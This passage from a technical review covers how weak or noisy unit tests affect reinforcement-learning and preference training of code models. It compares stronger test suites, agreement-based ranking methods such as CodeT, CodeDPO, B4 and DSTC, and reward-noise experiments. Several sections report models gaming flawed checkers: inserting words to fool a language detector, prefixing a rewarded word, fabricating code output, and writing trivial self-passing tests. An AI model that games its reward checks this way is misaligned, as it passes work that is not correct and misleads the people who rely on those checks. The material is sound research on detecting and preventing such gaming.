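Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that had earned a reward under the original tests but failed the added ones. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%) were verifiably wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks. The other programs were either unresolved or had failed because of faulty or undefined tests, disallowed inputs or resource limits. An early version of the audit had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, but this fell as Zhang found more defects in the added tests. Throughout training, around 15% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, so roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were verifiably wrong.

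Reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the added tests, but the resulting models were about as good. Models trained with the added tests scored 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The early audit again predicted where false positives would appear, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. The verifiably wrong share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, although Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

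### Why the weak tests did so little harm

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives was near its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow. It also stayed level in 800-step runs with the two other models, though a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. Zhang also sampled from the untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false positives. On 9 of them, among programs that passed the original tests and failed the added ones, the wrong output typical of that task was at least as common before training as after. On the task with the most such errors, all 55 verifiably wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

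This fits how GRPO works, since a false positive gets no more advantage than a correct program in the same group. The danger is groups where every passing program is a false positive. In the main experiment, these made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, so the lack of growth is somewhat surprising.

The bound on the difference offers limited reassurance because training improved the models so little. Both conditions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A difference of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the 1.5-point margin would be most of it.

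The added tests also had errors. About half of the programs that only the added tests rejected were not shown to be wrong, so the experiment compared a suite that accepts too many programs with one that rejects too many. The result shows whether switching to MBPP+ helps a small model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

Training on the original tests may also have hurt performance on the tasks that the audit had flagged. On the 47 flagged tasks in the held-out MBPP set, the models trained on the added tests scored 1.60 points higher, while on the other 81 there was practically no difference. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for most of the gap, and the deepseek model showed the opposite pattern. Zhang's conclusions apply only to short tasks, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps.

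### Studies that report gains

Several other studies found that better tests produced better models.

| Study | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.6% on medium problems, 32.9% on hard ones | 81.2% on medium problems, 34.0% on hard ones | LiveCodeBench |
| He, Choi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 37.0% | 39.4% | 105 LiveCodeBench problems |
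| *Arctic-SWE* | Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5% at best | 59.1% | 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks |

The gain in the two contest studies could come from catching more wrong programs or from rejecting fewer correct ones, since the replacement tests did both. The original CodeContests tests rejected nearly every correct program on thousands of problems, and TACO's tests rejected more than a fifth of correct programs in the comparison above.

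The HardTests result is also small. A difference of 2.5 points on 105 problems is fewer than three problems. Training with HardTests raised the model's score by only about one point from the untrained score of 38.5%. The 2.5-point difference grew to 7.7 points (64.8% against 57.1%) when each model had ten attempts per problem.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on repository tasks. They began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. For each task, a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone and ran the tests on them. At least one wrong patch passed on 5,351 tasks (30%). One of these tasks was to make the image library Pillow invert black-and-white images, but the test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

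The model then strengthened the tests for these tasks. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour, and the developers' fix still had to pass. Some changes were small. One suite contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which looks like it checks that a list has one item but only checks that it isn't empty. The model replaced it with a comparison against the exact expected list. This process produced stricter suites for 4,909 tasks, usually by adding about 30 lines of test code.

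Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained on the stronger tests scored higher at every matched checkpoint. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the other model solved at most 55.5% in 350 steps. With the stronger tests, the model appeared to learn its training tasks more slowly. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of them in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 40.9% for the other model. Some of the other model's successes were probably false positives.

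This is the best evidence so far that removing false positives can improve a model, because the tasks were identical and the original problem was specifically weak tests. But each version was run only once. Runs in the team's other experiments normally differed by up to about two points, and the 3.6-point gap is larger than that, but not by enough to make one run of each version conclusive. The team also didn't measure how many correct patches the stronger tests reject, and it checked on only 20 tasks whether those tests catch a known wrong patch.

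### What might explain the different results

The *Arctic-SWE* experiment used only tasks on which a plausible wrong patch had passed. In the MBPP experiment, the audit had flagged fewer than a third of the training tasks, so most of the reward was already sound. The SWE-Gym-Verified experiment, where added tests made no detectable difference, resembles the MBPP one because its new tests covered only a minority of the tasks.

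The quality of the added tests may matter just as much. Mutation produced most of the MBPP+ inputs, and a program passes only if its output matches the reference solution's, even where that solution differs from the task. The *Arctic-SWE* model was told not to test private details of the developers' fix, which probably made its tests fairer, though nobody has audited them as closely as Zhang audited MBPP+.

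Training on the repository tasks also produced much larger gains. From a starting score of 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-4B gained 11.7 points with the stronger tests and at most 8.1 with the original ones, a ratio of about 1.4. If the added tests had multiplied the two-point gain on MBPP by the same factor, the difference would have been about 0.9 points, just above Zhang's upper bound. The two studies' results are therefore closer than the differences of 0.2 and 3.6 points suggest, and the MBPP experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit of this size.

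Finally, MBPP and repository tasks may produce different kinds of wrong programs. MBPP false positives were mostly real attempts at the problem that contained a bug. In a repository, an agent can often make the reported symptom disappear without fixing the cause, and it could learn to do this on many tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts their models used, so this explanation remains untested.

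The evidence that added tests improve labels is much stronger than the evidence that they improve models. With valid inputs and proper checkers, augmented suites reduced both kinds of label error across thousands of contest problems. The reported training gains are small, come from experiments that also changed other things, or are based on single runs. Developers who also use the tests to measure progress still have good reason to add them, since Zhang's weaker suite overstated success on the training tasks by more than eight points.

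These training experiments all used reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a false positive often shares its group's update with correct programs, which dilutes its effect. A DPO pair has only one chosen program, so if that program is a false positive, the whole update favours it. The small difference on MBPP may therefore understate how much the same tests would affect a preference dataset, especially one with a single pair per task.

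## Ranking programs and generated tests by mutual agreement

All the methods for adding tests rely on at least one trusted program, but many prompts come with neither a trusted program nor tests. A developer can still have a model write several programs and several tests, run every program on every test, and look for agreement. Correct programs should all pass the same tests, because they all do what the task requires. Incorrect programs can fail in many different ways, so they should agree less often.

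### Scoring groups of programs

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to pick one program out of many. A model writes the programs and, from a separate prompt, assertions to serve as tests. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and a third program passes four. The scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks one of the two programs that agree, whereas ranking by the number of tests passed would pick the third.

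The same thing happened on a HumanEval task that asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 of the generated tests. Another 30 programs, which mishandled numbers equal to the threshold, passed 226, so at least eight of the tests must have been wrong. Ranking by passes alone would have put the buggy programs first. CodeT ranked the correct group first because it was about twice as large.

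OpenAI's code-davinci-002 generated 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The program CodeT picked was correct 65.8% of the time, compared with 47.0% for one drawn at random. CodeT helped much less on the competition-level problems in APPS, raising the figure from 1.8% to 2.2%.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two incorrect programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. It also groups programs only if they pass exactly the same tests, so a correct program that times out on one test no longer counts towards its group's score.

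### CodeDPO's update rule

*CodeDPO* gives credit for partial agreement. Every program $c_i$ and every test $t_j$ has a score, which starts at 1. Let $L_{ij}$ be 1 if program $c_i$ passes test $t_j$ and 0 otherwise. In round $k$, the scores change to

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_k(c_i)&=(1-d)\,s_{k-1}(c_i)+d\sum_j L_{ij}\,s_{k-1}(t_j),\\
s_k(t_j)&=(1-d)\,s_{k-1}(t_j)+d\sum_i L_{ij}\,s_{k-1}(c_i).
\end{aligned}
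$$

A program gains the scores of the tests it passes, and a test gains the scores of the programs that pass it. The damping factor $d$ sets how much of the new score comes from these gains and how much from the old score. The idea comes from PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 programs and 15 tests per task at a temperature of 1.5, a high setting that makes the attempts more varied. This gave 225 pass or fail results per task, and they ran ten rounds with $d=0.85$. The chosen program comes from the top of the ranking and the rejected program from the bottom, unless their scores are too close.

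"Too close" has to mean close relative to the size of the scores, because the scores grow quickly. If all 15 programs pass all 15 tests, every score is multiplied by 0.15 + 0.85 × 15 = 12.9 in each round and exceeds 100 billion after ten. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule that avoids this growth. In each round, a program's score is the share of the tests it passes, weighted by the tests' scores, so it stays between 0 and 1. After enough rounds, the two rules normally settle on the same ranking.

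Useless tests that every program passes, such as `assert True`, can bias the ranking towards whatever most programs do. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that these tests do no harm because they add the same amount to every program's score. But in the next round, the higher program scores raise the scores of the other tests, and tests that more programs pass gain more. It is therefore safer to remove any test that every program passes before computing the scores.

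### A worked example

Suppose a model writes four programs and three tests. Programs c1 and c2 are right. They pass t1 and t2 but fail t3, so t3 is a wrong test. Programs c3 and c4 are wrong; c3 passes only t3, and c4 passes t1 and t3. The table shows the scores with $d=0.5$ when program and test scores are updated together.

| | Passes, or is passed by | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
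| c1 and c2 (right) | t1, t2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| c3 (wrong) | t3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.625 |
| c4 (wrong) | t1, t3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.875 |
| t1 | c1, c2, c4 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.25 | 5.375 |
| t2 | c1, c2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.625 |
| t3 (wrong) | c3, c4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.875 |

Counting passes can't separate c1 from c4, because each passes two tests. Their scores are also equal for the first two rounds. Two programs pass t2 and two pass t3, but those that pass t3 include the weak c3, so t2 has more weight than t3 by the end of round 2. In round 3, this puts c1 ahead of c4, by 4.0 to 3.875. The gap then widens until c4's score settles at about 79% of c1's.

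The sample code in *CodeDPO* updates the tests first, then uses their new scores to update the programs. This breaks the tie one round earlier but doesn't change the ranking.

If a second wrong program, c5, passes the same tests as c4, t3 rises to 2.0 in round 1 while t2 stays at 1.5. In round 2, c4 and c5 reach 3.0, while the right programs reach only 2.75. The wrong programs stay ahead and finish with scores about 10% higher.

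CodeT would score both groups 2 × 2 = 4, a tie. CodeDPO's rule ranks the wrong programs higher because c3 also supports t3, even though it behaves differently from c4 and c5. Partial credit protects a correct program that fails one test by accident, but it also lets different wrong programs support the same wrong test.

Agreement therefore helps when errors are scattered but fails when programs and tests reflect the same misreading of the task. CodeT failed this way on a HumanEval task that asks for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". The intended sum is of the first and last numbers. Four programs summed the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT chose an incorrect program because that group scored higher, at 552 (4 × 138) against 474 (3 × 158). Ranking programs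 only by the number of tests passed would have selected a correct one.

For preference data, a shared misreading can be worse than a weak test. In the five-program example, a wrong program scores highest and c3, which is also wrong, scores lowest, so both programs in the pair are wrong. If the model had written a third copy of c4 instead of c3, the right programs would have scored lowest and the pair would have been inverted. Inverted pairs are rare when false positives and false negatives occur independently, but here one misreading causes both.

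### When agreement is the best available rule

In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) asked what the best choice would be for a developer who sees only the table of passes and failures. They assumed that at least one program is correct, that all correct programs pass exactly the correct tests, and that every other result depends only on whether the program and the test are correct. An incorrect program passes a correct test with one unknown probability and an incorrect test with another. The best choice is then the most probable labeling of all the programs and tests as correct or incorrect, given the results.

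Their practical method, B4, considers one CodeT group at a time. It supposes that the group's $n_x$ programs are the right ones and the $n_y$ tests they pass are the right tests. Let $N$ and $M$ be the total numbers of programs and tests. The remaining programs have $m_1=(N-n_x)n_y$ results on the supposedly right tests, including $n_1$ passes, and $m_0=(N-n_x)(M-n_y)$ results on the supposedly wrong ones, including $n_0$ passes. The group's score is

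$$
\begin{aligned}
&B(n_1+1,\;m_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\;m_0-n_0+\beta_0)\\
&\quad\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\;N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\;M-n_y+1),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $B(p,q)=\int_0^1 u^{p-1}(1-u)^{q-1}\,du$ is the Beta function. The two settings express beliefs held before seeing the results. A large $\alpha$ favours large groups, as CodeT does. A large $\beta_0$ expresses the belief that wrong programs almost never pass wrong tests, since a program would need to have the very bug that the test expects. Chen, Hong and colleagues used 1,000 for $\alpha$ and between 10,000 and 1,000,000 for $\beta_0$.

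With these settings, B4 chooses the right programs in the four-program example and the wrong ones in the five-program example. In the five-program example, the wrong group's score is $\beta_0/4$ times the right group's, so B4 chooses wrongly whenever $\beta_0$ is above 4. The assumption that errors rarely coincide helps B4 when errors are scattered, but makes it strongly favor a shared error. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that misread tasks break this assumption and suggest a larger $\beta_0$ for them. That seems backwards, because a larger $\beta_0$ makes shared errors even less likely under the model.

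They also proved conditions under which the simpler rules work. Counting passes becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but it gets worse as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them is increasingly likely to pass as many tests as a correct program by luck. For CodeT, the outcome depends on how common correct programs are. Suppose that 20% of programs are correct and pass 10 tests, while 15% share a bug and pass 15 tests. Per 100 programs, the correct group scores about 200 (20 × 10) and the wrong group about 225 (15 × 15). The wrong group therefore tends to win, and sampling more programs makes this more certain.

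In tests with real models, B4 beat CodeT by an average relative margin of 10–12% on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. On the hardest set, competition problems from APPS, it picked a correct program up to 24.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for CodeT and 7.0% for a random choice.

These figures also leave out every problem the model never solved, which a preference pipeline can't do without trusted tests. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) applied B4 to 1,345 stored sets of 16 programs, most of them for contest problems. In 774 of the sets (58%), no program passed the held-out tests. A selection rule still ranks the programs in such a set, and any pair built from that set contains two wrong programs. In one set where all 16 programs were wrong, one program passed all 15 generated tests and 12 passed only one test.

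Cai mainly tested whether a more exact calculation would choose better programs. B4 scores only whole groups and selects the most probable overall assignment, which may not contain the program most likely to be correct. Cai derived the exact probability that each program is correct under the same assumptions. With the published settings, this did not change the choice in any of the 1,345 new sets or in 807 older ones. Over a grid of 80 settings, it changed the choice in 85 of 107,600 comparisons on the new sets, and four of those changes helped while five hurt. A more exact calculation therefore offers almost no further gain, and better results will have to come from better tests or better assumptions.

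The assumptions do fail in practice. In 156 of Cai's sets, at least two programs passed all the held-out tests but got different results on the generated tests, which can't happen in B4's model if those programs are all correct. Cai notes that the held-out tests were incomplete, so some of these programs may have been wrong.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derived how accurate generated tests must be for counting passes to work. Let $q$ be the share of right programs, $q'$ the desired probability of choosing a right one, and $c$ the average share of a program's branches that the tests reach. With $N$ programs and $M$ independent test suites, each assertion must be right with probability

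$$
p\;\ge\;\frac{1+\sqrt{\dfrac{2}{M}\ln\!\Big(\dfrac{1-q}{1-q'}\,N\Big)}}{1+c}.
$$

With 15 programs, 30% of them correct, 95% coverage and a target of 90%, test suites must be about 92% accurate if there are 15 of them and about 67% accurate if there are 100. More suites can make up for lower accuracy only if their errors are independent, because 100 suites that share one misreading provide little more evidence than a single suite.

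### DSTC pairs programs with tests

In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accepted that some generated tests would be wrong and changed what the model learns from them. For each task, the model writes several responses, each with a program and a test suite. The pipeline runs every program on every suite and makes four selections.

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most suites.
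2. The chosen suite is the one that the fewest programs pass, among those that the chosen program passes.
3. The rejected suite is the one that the most programs pass, among those that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest suites, among those that fail the rejected suite.

The pipeline then joins each program to its suite with the sentence "The provided code should satisfy the following assertions". The chosen response is a program followed by tests it passes, and the rejected response is a program followed by tests it fails. The label is therefore true in a narrow sense even if a suite is wrong, because the model learns to prefer code that passes the tests that follow it.

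The second selection can pick a wrong test suite, because few programs pass a wrong suite, just as few pass a demanding one. In the four-program example, c1, c2 and c4 tie for the most passes. If the pipeline picks c4, it then chooses suite t3, and the model learns to prefer a wrong program together with a wrong test.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used tests written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to estimate how many of their programs were correct. They reported the share of sound pairs and the share of correct programs on each side. The other rows of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

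| Kind of pair | Baseline | DSTC |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Both wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Both right | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Inverted | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The selection rule removed more than half of the inverted pairs, but nearly half of all pairs still contained two wrong programs. Inversions were also rarer than the 8% of DSTC pairs expected if the chosen and rejected programs were right or wrong independently of each other. The likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, so a task with a right program on the rejected side is usually easy enough to have one on the chosen side too. However, the larger model's tests may contain some of the same misreadings, in which case the true number of inversions would be higher.

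DPO on these pairs raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct's HumanEval+ score from 62.2% to 66.5%, a gain of seven problems, while ordinary DPO left it at 62.2%. On MBPP+, ordinary DPO scored slightly higher than DSTC, at 62.2% against 61.9%. DSTC's HumanEval+ score fell to 65.2% without the joined tests and to 62.2% without the selection rule, so the choice of programs and tests probably mattered more than the format.

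### How well CodeDPO's ranking worked

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared their ranking with two simpler ones on HumanEval, using the benchmark's own tests to decide which programs were correct. They then trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on pairs from each ranking. The table gives each ranking's rank correlation with true correctness.

| How the pairs were made | Rank correlation | HumanEval after training | HumanEval+ after training |
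|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| Random pairs | – | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Requiring a program to pass all tests | 0.61 | 34.8% | 29.9% |
| Counting passes | 0.77 | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| CodeDPO's scores | 0.86 | 42.1% | 38.0% |

Better rankings were associated with better models. Requiring a program to pass every generated test performed worst of the three methods, because a single wrong test can then reject every correct program. The correlation rose from 0.74 with five programs and tests per task to 0.86 with 15, and was no higher with 50.

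CodeDPO also compared its rule with CodeT's on a larger model, MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval before training. Training raised this to 83.5% with CodeDPO's scores, 78.7% with counting and 76.2% with CodeT's scores. However, CodeT normally groups 100 programs, and the 15 used here may be too few for exact matches to form large groups.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the preferences. The programs came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a stronger model than those being trained, so the smaller models could also learn by copying. When Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3B model on the top-ranked programs alone, it scored 39.0% on HumanEval, achieving about 70% of the full gain. Random pairs may have done damage for a similar reason, since CodeDPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen program, and a random sample drawn at a temperature of 1.5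 is often a poor one to imitate.

CodeDPO scored higher than *PLUM*, which uses GPT-4 tests, in 15 of 20 cases across five models and four benchmarks. This suggests that ranking by agreement can compete with tests from a strong model, but the two projects also used different prompts and programs.

These results are from 2024 and cover models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't measure how many of their pairs were tied or inverted. That number can't be read from the 0.86 correlation, which was measured on HumanEval's human-written problems. A model wrote the training tasks, and vague wording in them could cause more shared misreadings.

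### How often programs and tests share an error

The *CodeT* experiments give a rough idea of how often agreement fails. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001, an older and weaker model, had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem. Newer models should misread simple tasks like these far less often, but harder tasks leave more room for misreading.

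Tests are especially likely to repeat a program's mistake if the model writes them after seeing the program. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code often expected the faulty behaviour. Their fault-detection rate was 14%, significantly lower than for tests written independently. CodeT and CodeDPO avoid this by generating tests from the task description alone. DSTC's prompt asks for the program and then the tests in the same response, so its tests may repeat the program's mistakes. Running each test suite on the programs from other responses helps only if those programs have different faults.

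Tests from a different model may also help. CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2022, scored 36.7% on HumanEval when CodeT used CodeGen's own tests and 47.7% when it used tests from code-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002 was also the better model, so its tests may have helped because they were more accurate rather than more independent.

Agreement can filter tests as well as programs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes ConVerTest, which uses CodeT's method to discard generated tests that don't fit the consensus. If the consensus is based on a misreading of the problem, this removes the correct tests, which are the only evidence against it.

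### Training the programmer and the tester together

Some recent projects try to improve both programs and tests by training a model to write them at the same time. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning and no trusted tests. In each step, a rule such as CodeT or B4 selects a group of programs, each of which receives a reward of 1. A test receives a reward if a program drawn from the group passes it, and a further reward for rejecting mutants, which are copies of that program with small artificial bugs. The second reward discourages tests like `assert True`.

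Before training, ZeroCoder discards tasks whose results vary too little. It measures variety by the rank of the table of passes and failures, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the table. Someone building preference pairs could use the same filter to find tasks that might yield a clear pair. The filter doesn't detect misreadings, though. In the worked example, the rank is 3 both before and after c5 is added.

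With B4 as the selection rule, ZeroCoder improved the code generation of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by 14.5% relative to its starting score. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that a fixed rule becomes less accurate as training changes the model, because its assumptions about how often programs and tests are right stop holding. When they used as few as ten problems with known answers to readjust B4's settings during training, the gain rose to 21.6%, close to the result of training with trusted tests. For an offline dataset, this suggests labeling a few tasks by hand for each new model and using them to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$.

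A model that writes both programs and tests may also learn to write trivial tests. If it can see a program while writing tests for it, it can earn rewards by writing tests that the program is sure to pass, which Wang, Yan and colleagues call self-collusion. *Code-A1* prevents this by giving its two models opposite goals, so that the tester earns more when the programs fail. Because the tester could then earn rewards from wrong tests that no program can pass, *Code-A1* checks each test against a reference solution. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that simple rewards lead to trivial tests, and it relies on trusted tests to judge the programs. Both methods need trusted solutions or tests, which agreement is meant to replace.

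## Why random and persistent label errors affect training differently

Reruns, audits, added tests and agreement all leave some wrong labels, and two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can still produce different models because some errors are random and others are persistent. If a stalled machine causes a correct program to fail, the error is random. The next correct program will probably pass, so most of the data contradicts the error. The error in Task 11 is persistent because its tests accept every copy of `delete_all`, and nothing in the data contradicts those labels.

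Most of the evidence on this difference comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have deliberately corrupted the rewards.

### Four ways to flip test results

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of its three tests that it passed. The results for each problem form a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers flipped passes and failures in this table in four ways, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. They then tested the trained models on 90 other problems, scoring them with the correct test results.

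The table gives the average share of tests passed at the end of training, with a flip probability of 10%.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for all 16 programs | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All of one program's results | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Single results | 85.2% | 86.4% |

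Flipping results for one program at a time did more damage than flipping them for the whole group. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The researchers tested whole-group flips more thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each flip rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean runs scored 89.0%. The noisy runs stayed within one point of that at flip rates up to 20%, but lost two points at 30% and more than eight at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible.

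### Why flipping a whole group only weakens the signal

Write $r_i$ and $A_i$ for a program's reward and advantage, and $\bar r$ and $s$ for the group's mean reward and standard deviation. Flipping every result turns $r_i$ into $1-r_i$ and the mean into $1-\bar r$, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The new advantage is

$$
A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{s}=-A_i.
$$

If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

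$$
(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.
$$

In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of +1.73. With a flip rate of 20%, its average advantage falls to 1.04, which is still positive. Each problem appeared about 33 times during training, so roughly 7 of its groups pushed the model in the wrong direction and 26 in the right direction. The scaling is exact only for the average update at a fixed point in training, because GRPO limits large updates and the optimizer rescales them.

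Flipping each program's reward independently changes the average reward in the same way, but it can also create a difference where none existed. Suppose all 16 programs fail every test. Flipping the whole table gives them all the same reward, so the group still provides no training signal. If each program's reward instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one wrong program earns a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +3.87. Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results, since flipping one test for the whole group also can't give different rewards to programs that behaved alike.

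Real execution errors usually resemble the more harmful kind, because a timeout or a lost connection typically fails one program without affecting the others. The tolerance for 20% noise therefore applies to an unusually mild kind of error.

### True positives minus false positives

Rad and colleagues worked out what independent errors do over a whole training run. A right program passes with probability $1-b$ and a wrong one with probability $a$, so their expected rewards differ by

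$$
J=(1-b)-a,
$$

the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a large group, the expected advantages therefore differ by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $u$ is the probability that the model writes a wrong program, then in the simplest case, with one kind of right program and one kind of wrong program, it changes at the rate

$$
\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\,\big[u(1-u)\big]^2,
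$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other factors are positive, so learning reverses where $J$ changes sign, the boundary described earlier. Above it, the size of $J$ affects only the speed. When whole groups flip, $a$ and $b$ both equal $p$, and $J$ is the factor $1-2p$ again.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They sampled eight programs for each problem and decided independently for each program whether to flip its verdict. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives the average of five runs per setting after 1,410 steps.

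| False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved clearly when $J$ was positive and got much worse when $J$ was negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one, as the theory predicts.

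With $J$ at 0.3, false negatives did slightly less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and $1/t$ with them. But that result implies that false positives do less harm in the long run, the opposite of what they observed.

The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a direct calculation with groups of eight gives an expected advantage gap of about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. For a problem that it solves 87% of the time, the two figures swap. Most of these problems were hard for the model, so false positives should have slowed its learning more than false negatives.

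The theory assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing, but with a weak test suite the chance varies between programs. $J$ can therefore be high on average even if the tests for Task 11 do not distinguish `delete_ends` from `delete_all`. The theory also predicts that when several kinds of program earn full reward, training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If that was `delete_all`, training would reinforce the bug even with a positive average $J$.

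### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. When trained with an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. The researchers then introduced specific faults into the checker.

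Faults that rejected correct answers only delayed learning. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers, and both models then learned to do the arithmetic.

Checker faults that let wrong answers pass did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the true value, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the same reward. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value rewarded fewer wrong answers but produced a worse model, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently high or low.

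Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving below the level reached with clean labels. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code, made up the code's output, and by the end of training got almost no answers right.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase tended to be better or worse than the others in their group. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase went with worse answers, and stalled learning if it went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually disappeared.

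The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. The checker that rejected English started with $J$ near zero, yet the models learned. Other checkers started with very few false positives and still caused a collapse. The equation from Rad and colleagues allows the rates to change during training, but a developer who measures them only at the start can't tell what the final rates will be.

Using the true checker in one step out of ten prevented most of the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it in half of the steps.

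### Whether code tests have the same weakness

The arithmetic experiments left code for future work, but Plesner and colleagues came close to testing persistent errors in code when they stopped running the MBPP tests and used a language model to predict whether each would pass. They ran this judge without random sampling, so it should tend to repeat its mistakes. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the clean runs. They trained with each judge only once, and the judges differed in both their error rates and the mistakes they made.

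In Zhang's MBPP experiment, by contrast, the share of false positives stayed level during training. One likely reason is that the model didn't encounter any one weakness often enough to learn to exploit it. A gap in one task's tests is of little use on another task, whereas a phrase that fools a checker works on every task.

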